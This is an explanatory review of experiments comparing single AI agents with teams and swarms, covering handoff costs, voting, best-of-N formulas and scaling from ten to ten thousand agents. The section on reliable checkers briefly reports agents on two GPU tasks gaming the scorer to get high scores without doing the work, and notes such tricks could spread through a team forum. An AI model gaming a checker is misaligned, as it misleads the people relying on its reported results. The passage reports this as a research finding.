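In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) propose a simple model that can produce either result. A task is a chain of steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability ε(c, b), where c is the number of tokens in the agent's context and b is the number it may spend on thinking. In the model, this probability never falls as the context grows and never rises as the thinking budget grows.

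If steps fail independently, their success probabilities multiply. Adding is easier, so Anchan and Sen give each step a loss, g = −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the step's probability of failure. When ε is small, the loss is almost equal to it, so a 1% chance of failure gives a loss of about 0.01. The probability of completing the task is e^(−total loss).

A single agent carries its whole history, so its context grows with every step. The extra loss this causes, compared with a fresh agent, is the attention tax. A group can avoid it by starting each new agent in a fresh context with a summary of the work so far. But the summary may omit or garble something, and the resulting loss is the handoff tax. Writing the summary also uses tokens, which leaves fewer for thinking if both share a budget.

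On a long enough task, splitting the work helps if a fresh agent, over all its steps, avoids more risk of failure from a long context than one handoff adds. If the risk of failure doesn't depend on context length, a single agent does at least as well on a task of any length. This agrees with Tran and Kiela's conclusion, since context length would do no harm if an agent used its context perfectly.

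Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. They assume a loss per step of 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context, and a handoff tax of 0.02. At step t the single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so its loss is 0.007 + 0.002t. Its chance of failure rises from about 0.9% at the first step to about 19% at the hundredth.

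Now suppose that a new agent takes over after every transaction. Each one after the first has 1,700 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff tax. The single agent's loss per step passes this level at step 12. It has a lead from the earlier steps, though, so the group's total loss is lower only for ledgers of 22 transactions or more (0.650 against 0.660 at that length). Handing over every five transactions works better because the group pays the handoff tax less often. These are the resulting chances of completing the whole ledger:

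| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen also ran a ledger task with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Some entries reversed earlier transactions and identified them only by number, so agents needed information about those transactions. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen had the model process the same five transactions once with the full history and once with only a note.

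A group that changed agents every five transactions got the final balance right in 64 of 100 ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49 for a single agent. With 50 transactions the counts were 18 and 4, and with 100 they were 10 and 0. On the longest ledgers, the group and the single agent each wrote about 10,000 tokens, but the single agent read about ten times as much text because it reread its history at every step.

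The model correctly predicted which side would win at all three lengths. It also predicted the group's success rate to within 9 percentage points on a measure that leaves out percentage fees. Two weaknesses of the test are that Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after the runs and that they tested no ledgers near the predicted crossover at 10 transactions.

The advantage in this model comes from a fresh context, so a single agent that periodically summarised its work and cleared its history could gain just as much. The attention tax also varies with the task. In a separate test, the same model answered arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its rate of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the rate at which it failed to put the answer in the requested format rose from 0% to 25.5%.

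### A million steps without an error

Splitting has worked best on a task where almost nothing is lost when one agent hands work to another. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that write out the whole solution alone rarely solve the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

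Meyerson and colleagues used copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as agents and asked each one for a single move in a puzzle. The agent received a general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. For each move, agents answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format because these were more often wrong. It completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

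Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote. The first answer to lead by k votes is then right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If p is 0.999, a system without voting has essentially no chance of making more than a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. This assumes that agents make mistakes independently. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong in both, although one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting.

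Voting on entire solutions would be as useless as voting on whole programs, but splitting the task lets the agents correct each error before the next move depends on it.

But voting can't make up for a bad handoff. With the handoff tax of 0.02 from the ledger example, a million handoffs would make failure virtually certain even if every move were perfect. Anchan and Sen calculate that the tax must be around one in a million or less. Meyerson and colleagues could achieve this because the next agent needs only the positions of the disks, the strategy and the previous move. The message loses nothing relevant, so the result is consistent with the data processing inequality. Each agent also avoids a long context.

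Few tasks are this easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and a short computer program could solve the same puzzle. Splitting also helps little when a model fails at the individual steps. A hand-built group using GPT-5 far outscored a vote on the SMFR test, but a similar group raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1% to 22.6%.

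## Do teams beat independent agents on long tasks whose results can be checked?

On some tasks, such as speeding up a piece of software or filling the gaps in a formal proof, an agent has hours to work and a program scores every solution it submits. Independent agents can use best-of-N here, which is hard to beat. But teams also have an opportunity they don't have on short questions, because an agent that makes progress in the second hour can tell the others, who have the rest of the day to build on it.

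### A hundred agents, arranged three ways

Wang and colleagues compared 100 independent agents with ten teams of ten on 12 tasks, from locating a source of groundwater pollution to writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). Members of a team shared a forum, but the teams had no contact with one another. All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and worked for 12 hours, or six on a task about exploiting a flaw in a web browser. The researchers counted only the best score from each set of 100 agents. Higher scores are better on every task, but the scales differ between tasks.

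| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity survey analysis | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Groundwater pollution source | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph Node Classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Ad placement | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Carleson (formal proof) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Load balancing across GPUs | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
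| Active Learning (choosing data to label) | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Browser exploit | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (GPU code) | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (GPU code) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| SwinMLP (GPU code) | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Structural design | 11.06 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

The team won on eight tasks with ten agents on each side, and the teams won on ten tasks with 100. Their average lead was 10% with ten agents and 27% with 100, but much of this comes from the Carleson task, where agents had to fill gaps in a long mathematical proof. Without that task, the average leads are about 3% and 12%. The last column is also noisy because each task had only ten or eleven team runs, so the best of ten teams is close to a single observation.

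The two losses at 100 agents have different likely explanations. On Kimi-Linear Decode, almost every attempt failed and no agent had a working program for the first several hours, so they had little to share. On Active Learning, the difference was only 0.01, and agents received no official score until the deadline.

On four of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also put all 100 agents in one team. Ten teams of ten beat the big team on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the big team scored below the best of 100 independent agents. But they ran the big team only once or twice per task, and its forum was harder to use because the index showed only the newest 100 posts and any older ones the agent hadn't read, whereas members of small teams saw every post.

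Teams gained less with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which often did well alone. Across eight of the tasks, teams led at every budget on three and tied on three. Independent agents led by about a point on the proof task, and they led on the browser task until both groups reached the maximum score.

### Why ten teams can beat a hundred agents

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a formula for the expected best score. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best score of N attempts is μ + σ × a, where a is the expected highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

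To approximate a, look for the level u that about one draw in N exceeds. The chance that a draw exceeds u shrinks roughly like e^(−u²/2), so N × e^(−u²/2) is about 1, which gives u ≈ √(2 ln N). A budget of B agents in teams of k pays for N = B/k attempts. Therefore

expected best ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln(B/k))

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation for teams of size k. For independent agents, k is 1. For one big team, k equals B, the logarithm is zero and only the mean remains. A big team may have a high mean, but it gets nothing from selection.

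The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so a team loses little by making fewer attempts. Cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 10 lowers a from 2.51 to 1.54. These values are exact, and the rest of this calculation uses exact values too, because the approximation is too high for small N (it gives 3.03 and 2.15).

On Graph Node Classification, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5:

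- best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 (measured: 81.5)
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 (measured: 95.1)

Selection adds 16.5 points less for the teams than for the independent agents, but the teams start 26.9 points higher. The experiment didn't equalize token use, and agents in teams used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, depending on the task. However, the formula predicts that doubling the independent agents to 200 would raise their best score only to 84.5, so the extra tokens probably don't explain the teams' lead on this task.

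The formula predicts the winner correctly on nine of the 12 tasks, but it can be badly wrong about the size of the lead. On ad placement, a few failed runs with very low scores raised the standard deviation to 17.9. Because the formula treats the spread as equal in both directions, it predicted that the best of 100 agents would score 107 on a scale that stops at 100. The actual figure was 77.3. The formula therefore predicted a 28% loss for the teams, which won narrowly. On KDA Chunk Forward, independent agents' scores clustered below a ceiling near 12. The formula predicted a best score of 15.5 for them, and so predicted almost none of the teams' 40% lead.

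On Graph Node Classification, giving independent agents twelve hours instead of six raised their average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing a forum averaged 57.4 after six hours, about the same as the better of two independent agents (57.6). With two agents, then, the gain came from having a second attempt rather than from communication.

### Building on a breakthrough

The formula does not explain why a team's average is higher. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation and tests it on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and what a player learns on early levels helps on later ones. The agents, all Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no assigned roles. Teammates wrote to a shared log and had to claim different approaches. They could adopt a teammate's approach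 only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then had to keep one variation of their own.

Park and colleagues ran 64 single agents and 20 teams of each size on each of 25 games. Teams of five won 8.0% of their games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. For groups of three, the figures were 4.6% and 1.4%. It would take 33 independent agents to match a team of five. However, all of the five-agent teams' wins came from four of the 25 games.

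None of the 64 single agents won LP85, one of those games, while teams of five won it in 65% of trials. Sampling luck does not plausibly explain the gap. With no wins in 64 attempts, the upper end of a 95% interval for a single agent's chance of winning is about 4.6%. At that rate, at least one of five independent agents would win only about 21% of the time.

The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the extra writing doesn't explain the gain. Matching a team of five would take 33 independent agents, which would write 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. These counts exclude the text that agents read. On LP85, one agent with the combined action budget of five cleared no level in more than 10% of its runs. When five agents had to share the action budget of one, the team never got past the first level and did worse than a single agent, so each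 member needs enough resources to discover something worth sharing.

Park and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a simple model of a task in stages. An independent agent must complete every stage itself, while in a team everyone moves on as soon as one member completes a stage. Suppose one agent would need 1, 5 and 2 hours for three stages, and another would need 4, 1 and 3. Each would take 8 hours alone, but together they take 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

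A team's advantage over independent agents grows with the number of stages in the task. In a simple model, a task has ten stages that each take an agent one hour on average, with an equal chance of a breakthrough at every moment. If five agents work independently for five hours each, each has a 3% chance of finishing all ten stages, and the chance that at least one finishes is 15%. If they work as a team and share their breakthroughs, the chance is over 99.9%. It drops to 54% if they copy one another so much that they pursue only two distinct searches. On a single-stage task, the team has no advantage. The model assumes that sharing takes no time or effort and that a checker confirms each stage, so real gains should be smaller.

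### What agents gain from each other's work

In another experiment by Park and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 agents had three hours to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, and the best of 60 independent agents, which had the same total working time, scored 0.883.

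The winning team reached its score through an idea that at first seemed to fail. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most others, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading the code. Its version was fast enough to try every rotation of a piece within the time limit, and the score passed 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. The strongest independent agent had tried the contact idea too, but made less progress with it in three hours.

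A team can also use work that best-of-N would discard. Park and colleagues gave four GPT-5.6 Sol agents 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping at least 99.4% accuracy on a test set. The team's best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best program by a human. Late in the run, one agent had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970. It combined its version with a component designed by another agent, reducing the size to 1,959 bytes, and that other agent then removed two more. This is a single team run, but the log records where each part came from.

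Communication also has drawbacks. The digit team trailed the independent agents for about the first hour. In the groundwater task of Wang and colleagues, each agent could submit only one answer every two minutes, so agents began announcing on the forum what they would try next. In two runs where the researchers could check these announcements, 43% named an untried answer that the agent then promptly submitted. About a third named an answer that a teammate had tried minutes before.

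### Is one isolated agent a fair baseline for a swarm?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, used groups of up to 48 agents on an open problem in physics. In some materials, electrons can collectively behave like particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. Heat easily destroys this state, but a larger energy gap protects it better. The agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, looked for theoretical materials with larger gaps by adjusting as many as 756 coefficients. A simulation tested each candidate on several small model systems, and the candidate's score was the smallest factor by which the gap grew in any of them.

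The agents in this system, called MOSAIC, had no manager and communicated through a message board. The researchers ran one swarm of each size and six isolated agents, with the same tools and instructions, from each of two starting points.

| | Gain, start 1 | Tokens, start 1 | Gain, start 2 | Tokens, start 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of 5 | 7.06× | 271 million | 16.29× | 173 million |
| Swarm of 18 | 10.56× | 458 million | 15.62× | 423 million |
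| Swarm of 48 | 10.76× | 936 million | 16.05× | 979 million |
| One isolated agent | 1.1× to 3.2× | 57 million on average | none to 11.5× | 51 million on average |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger budget doesn't explain the swarms' advantage, because each swarm agent used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. But a swarm's result draws on the work of all its members, and the swarm of 48 used as many tokens as about 16 isolated agents from the first starting point and 19 from the second. Zhang and colleagues ran only six isolated agents, while a fair baseline would be the best of 16 or 19.

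The formula from Wang and colleagues roughly estimates what the missing agents might have added. Using the mean and spread of the six runs, it predicts that the best of 16 isolated agents would reach a gain of about 3.3 from the first starting point, far below 10.76. From the second, the best of 19 would reach about 12, much closer to 16.05. Both estimates are uncertain because six runs provide little information about rare successes. The second is especially weak because half of the isolated agents at that starting point found nothing that passed every test.

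The swarms of five provide a better comparison. Each used fewer tokens and simulations than the six isolated agents combined, which used about 340 million tokens and 2,600 simulations from the first starting point, and about 310 million tokens and 2,400 simulations from the second. The best isolated agents reached 3.2 and 11.5, while the swarms reached 7.06 and 16.29. Under PACE's directional rule, this counts as a coordination gain for both tokens and simulations, although there was only one swarm per starting point.

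The larger swarms made slow progress per token. When the swarm of 48 at the first starting point had used as many tokens as the two isolated agents that ran alongside it, it had gained 1.4, while the better of those two agents had gained 2.4. But the swarm progressed faster in elapsed time, overtaking the best isolated agent after 1.6 hours.

Communication mattered most when agents had to combine discoveries. Large gains required changing two kinds of coefficient together, amplitudes and phases, and different agents had found the useful amplitudes and the useful phases. In the swarm of 18 at the first starting point, 45% of the candidates changed both, compared with fewer than 1% of those from isolated agents. The swarm also tried 38 search strategies in the first two hours, while its two isolated counterparts tried six. The swarm tried fewer per agent, so its greater variety came from the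 number of agents and not from their conversations.

Failed attempts were useful here too. Two agents tested certain phase changes, gained less than 1% and gave up on them. Another agent realised that each change combined three components, only one of which helped. It kept that component and dropped the other two, which raised the swarm's best gain from 1.69 to 2.38.

### Teams with a manager

The agents in all these teams were equals. Wang and colleagues also ran managed teams on three tasks, and on each task these scored below both forum teams and independent agents at every budget. Forum teams rarely produced a leader of their own, and one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 runs. In one of these, the leader divided up the search and told a teammate to hold back, which cut that teammate's submissions by more than half for about fifty minutes. The team finished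 fourth of ten.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from managed teams. The teams were tested on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent is given a program it can run but whose code it cannot read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the new program from 0 to 1. A lead agent could delegate work during planning, coding, testing or all three. In the teams discussed below, the lead was GPT-5.6 Sol and waited for its workers to finish. The workers were either Sol or the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna.

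| Arrangement | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One Sol agent | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Sol workers at all stages | 0.631 | $2.29 |
| Sol workers for planning only | 0.634 | $1.12 |
| Sol workers for coding only | 0.596 | $0.78 |
| Luna workers for planning only | 0.601 | $0.40 |
| Luna workers for coding only | 0.564 | $0.43 |

In tests by Samway and colleagues, the best teams scored almost 6 points higher than one agent on a 100-point scale but cost three to six times as much. The researchers did not match budgets or compare the teams with the best of N independent attempts, so the higher scores may not be due to coordination.

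Their data allow a rough estimate of what best-of-N could achieve. Two runs of the single Sol agent differed by an average of 0.066 per task, so always picking the better run would raise the average score by half of that, or 0.033. If scores on a task vary roughly normally, the best of three runs would average about 0.627 for $1.14, close to the planning team's 0.634 for $1.12. The best of six would average about 0.651 for $2.28, above the 0.631 of the team that used workers at every stage. These estimates are upper limits, because the agents can't see the hidden tests and would sometimes pick the wrong version. But they could still compare each version's behaviour with the original program, so some of this improvement should be available without teamwork.

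The evidence for using cheap workers in planning is stronger. A team with Luna workers for planning scored 2.4 points higher than one Sol agent and cost about 5% more. During planning, workers run the original program with different inputs and report what it does, which gives the lead new evidence, as in the tasks where each agent holds part of the facts. Workers that write code give the lead pieces to fit together, and when Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored below a single Sol agent. Some models gained nothing from teamwork. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents scored no better than one such agent and usually cost about twice as much.

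Differences between the tasks may explain why managers did well here and badly in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. On ProgramBench, somebody has to assemble a single program, and the workers' reports help the lead do that. In Wang's experiments, every agent could write and score a complete solution, so waiting for instructions wasted time. Nobody has compared the two arrangements on ProgramBench. Samway and colleagues did let agents in managed teams message one another while they worked, but 84% of the messages in all-Sol teams went to the lead, and scores did not improve. All-Luna teams lost between 4 and 7 points.

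### Why a reliable checker matters

Teams can spread mistakes as quickly as discoveries, but agents that can score a teammate's solution can reject a bad one before building on it. Park and colleagues believe this is why their teams succeeded on the three tasks above. They contrast those tasks with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks whose official test runs only after the agents have finished. Teams of two succeeded in 60.7% of these tasks, better than one agent (52.5%) but slightly worse than two independent agents (62.4%).

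Another weakness of this comparison is that the team had to submit one joint result, while the independent agents submitted two and got credit if either passed the hidden test. The tasks also differed in many ways besides the checker. In two tasks from Wang and colleagues, Active Learning and load balancing, agents also didn't get the official score until the end. With ten agents per side, the team narrowly won Active Learning and lost load balancing. With 100, it lost Active Learning and won load balancing. None of these studies tested the checker's effect directly by switching it off while keeping the task the same.

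A flawed checker can also mislead a team. Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs on two GPU tasks because agents had found ways to get a high score without doing the work. Such a trick could reach every member of a forum within minutes.

Even a sound checker becomes less reliable when agents use it many times, since some solutions pass by luck. The 1,957-byte digit program classified 99.41% of the 10,000 test images correctly, one image more than the 99.4% target required, after the team had discarded variants that failed the same test. It might fall below the target on new images. Zhang and colleagues guarded against such luck by retesting their best materials on a model system the agents had not used in their search. The gaps grew by factors of 11.5 and 15.8 on that system, close to the 10.8 and 16.3 that the swarms had found.

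## How much does a larger group add?

Most teams in those experiments had ten members or fewer. Companies now run groups of a hundred agents, and OpenAI has run one of about ten thousand. A larger group may reach the same result sooner, or a better result by a deadline. It may also reach a result that a smaller group would never reach.

An experimenter can tell these benefits apart by recording each group's best score over time. Suppose two groups work on the same task and produce these (invented) scores:

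| Hours worked | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 100 agents | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The larger group reaches 40 points in two hours instead of eight, so it is four times as fast. It has twice the smaller group's score after two hours but no lead after 32. If the experiment stopped at two hours, it would be true that 100 agents scored twice as high, but readers might wrongly conclude that ten agents can't do the job. To show that a group can't do the job, an experimenter has to keep it running until its score stops rising.

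### Groups of up to 100 agents

Anthropic tested groups of different sizes for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the capabilities and safety report it published with the model in September 2026. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and larger groups added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the largest group's advantage was speed.

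Catching up in this way can also save money. Ten agents use as many agent-hours in 20 hours as 100 agents use in two, so if they catch up any earlier, they have done the same work in fewer agent-hours. But if a test has a maximum score that a small group can reach, every group ends with the same score. Such a test can't show whether a large group would solve an open problem that a small one can't.

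Other experiments also show small gains beyond the first few agents. In the physics search by Zhang and colleagues, going from 18 agents to 48 barely changed the best result. The ProgramBench study by Samway and colleagues at the AI company Cohere included teams with 2, 4, 8 and 16 cheap Luna workers under a Sol lead. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a Japanese press report on the study, one Sol agent scored 57.7%, a team with two planning workers 59.6% and a team with 16 planning workers 61.8%. The first two workers added 1.9 points, and the next 14 added only 2.2. The team of 16 workers cost about $0.78 per task, roughly twice as much as one Sol agent.

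Extra workers helped less with writing and testing code. Scores rose when the number of workers went from two to four, then fell slightly. Each planning worker ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so 16 workers gave the lead the results of about 112 runs, compared with 14 from two workers. Adding coding workers only divided the same plan into smaller pieces.

How many agents a group can use also depends on the model. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the main version. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them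 unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models merged most of theirs, but with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview this was largely because each agent worked in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most changes. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate shows that the agents avoided interfering with each other's work, not that larger groups produced more of value.

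Work that splits into separate parts doesn't have this problem. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared a forum. The Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, at a roughly constant rate, over 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21 over 6.5 million tokens, but Anthropic had told them to search only the core of each project. When the researchers counted only flaws in those core areas, the two methods needed similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The steady rate shows that the group hadn't run out of flaws to find, but Anthropic didn't vary the group's size, so it's unknown what 90 agents would have found.

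An operator can spend money on longer thinking instead of more agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a coding test, using two models at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

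### The "stepping on toes" parameter

Economists who study research describe the trade-off between speed and labour with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ (lambda). If one agent works at speed 1, n agents together work at speed n^λ. Ten agents are ten times as fast as one when λ is 1, and no faster when λ is 0. A job that takes one agent T hours takes n agents T ÷ n^λ hours, for a total of T × n^(1−λ) hours of labour.

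At λ = 0.6, ten agents are 10^0.6, or about 4, times as fast as one. They finish a 40-hour job in about 10 hours. Together they have then worked 100 hours, 2.5 times as much as the single agent. The penalty grows with the size of the group:

| Agents | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.6 | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Total labour at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 4.0× | 5.0× | 2.5× |
| 100 | 10× | 16× | 25× | 6.3× |
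| 10,000 | 100× | 251× | 631× | 40× |

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. According to Understanding AI, he considers this range very similar to economists' estimates for human teams.

The parameter λ can be calculated from the times two groups of different sizes need to reach the same score. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the times, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the sizes. If 10 agents need four hours and 30 agents need two, λ is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 0.63.

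Values can fall below 1 when agents wait for one another, spend time reading messages or do the same work twice. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a fantasy game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name.

An estimate of λ is reliable only for groups close in size to those tested. Some steps of a job must happen in order, and extra agents can't speed those up. If such steps make up 5% of a job, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent, but the formula with λ = 0.6 predicts that 10,000 agents would be 251 times as fast.

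A high λ also doesn't prove a coordination gain. If a task needs one lucky breakthrough, ten independent agents will find it in a tenth of the time on average, so λ is 1 even though they never communicate.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous open problem was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI describes its work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

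On September 1, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which are famous mathematics problems that each carry a prize, and on some easier problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They worked in separate groups and could message only members of their own group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they don't.

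Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). This took about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, it also switched the agents to a newer version of the model. It used its Codex software to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

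The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century of work by one agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

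This run shows that 10,000 agents can solve a very hard problem, but not how much the group's size contributed. Suppose 10,000 agents had a 90% chance of finding the proof within 88 hours. The last 9,000 added little if 1,000 agents would have had an 80% chance, but a lot if 1,000 would have had a 5% chance. OpenAI would most likely have seen the same success in either case. The model, the prompts and the sharing of ideas between groups also changed during the run, so day-to-day progress can't isolate the effect of size either. A useful comparison would be several runs of 1,000 agents with the same model, prompts and Euler solution, and with time to continue well beyond 88 hours.

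According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. Brown said "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of the credit to the underlying model.

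Brown's judgement deserves weight, since a leader of this work has little reason to play it down. But a percentage is hard to interpret when a result depends on two things. If an older model would have failed with any number of agents, and a single copy of the new model would also have failed, then the result required both the new model and multiple agents.

Understanding AI suggests that Brown may mean that one copy of the model would have found the proof eventually. Ord's range for λ gives a rough idea of how long that might have taken. At λ = 0.6, 1,000 agents would need about four times as long as 10,000, or around 15 days, and one agent would need about two and a half years. The single agent would need about one year if λ were 0.5 and about six years if it were 0.7. Ord's estimate is for a weaker model, and nobody knows whether it holds for groups this large. The calculation therefore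 shows only that a group can matter a great deal even if it only adds speed.

Smaller efforts also made progress on related problems. OpenAI's Euler solution took nearly 100 agents. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes how the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved three problems closely related to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician with a language model could now do all this work in a month. These cases suggest that the related results didn't require thousands of agents. However, two human experts chose the direction of one effort, and neither effort solved Navier–Stokes.

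### The case for logarithmic returns

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents mostly buys speed and does little to help a group solve harder problems. In a post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam distinguishes several ways in which output can respond to more input:

- **Linear:** twice as many agents produce twice as much, as when they do unrelated jobs.
- **Power law:** output grows as the input raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With 0.1, it takes 1,024 times.
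- **Logarithmic:** each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount, such as five points on a test.
- **Sub-logarithmic:** each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may stop growing altogether.

Naam concludes that, in the clearest evidence from larger teams, the ability to solve harder problems grows at most logarithmically with team size. The Opus 5.5 results fit this view, since going from one agent to ten added much more than going from ten to 100.

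This and Ord's power-law estimate can describe the same group, because Ord measures speed and Naam measures the difficulty of the problems a group can solve. Suppose that every tenfold increase in working time raises a score by 10 points. At λ = 0.6, a tenfold increase in agents makes the group four times as fast. That raises its score as much as working four times as long would, by 10 × log₁₀ 4, or about 6 points. Each further tenfold increase in agents adds another 6. A power law in speed therefore produces a logarithmic gain in score, and a group with a tenth as many agents can catch up by working four times as long.

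Naam argues mainly against the prediction that AI systems will soon improve themselves at an accelerating rate. In some models behind that prediction, adding researchers has much larger benefits. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of agents would make the pace only about 1.5 times as fast.

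These figures measure slightly different things. Chan and colleagues refer to "effective" research labour, which can also grow when each researcher becomes more capable, whereas λ concerns only the number of agents. Naam's objection is therefore strongest against forecasts that rely mainly on running more copies of the same model.

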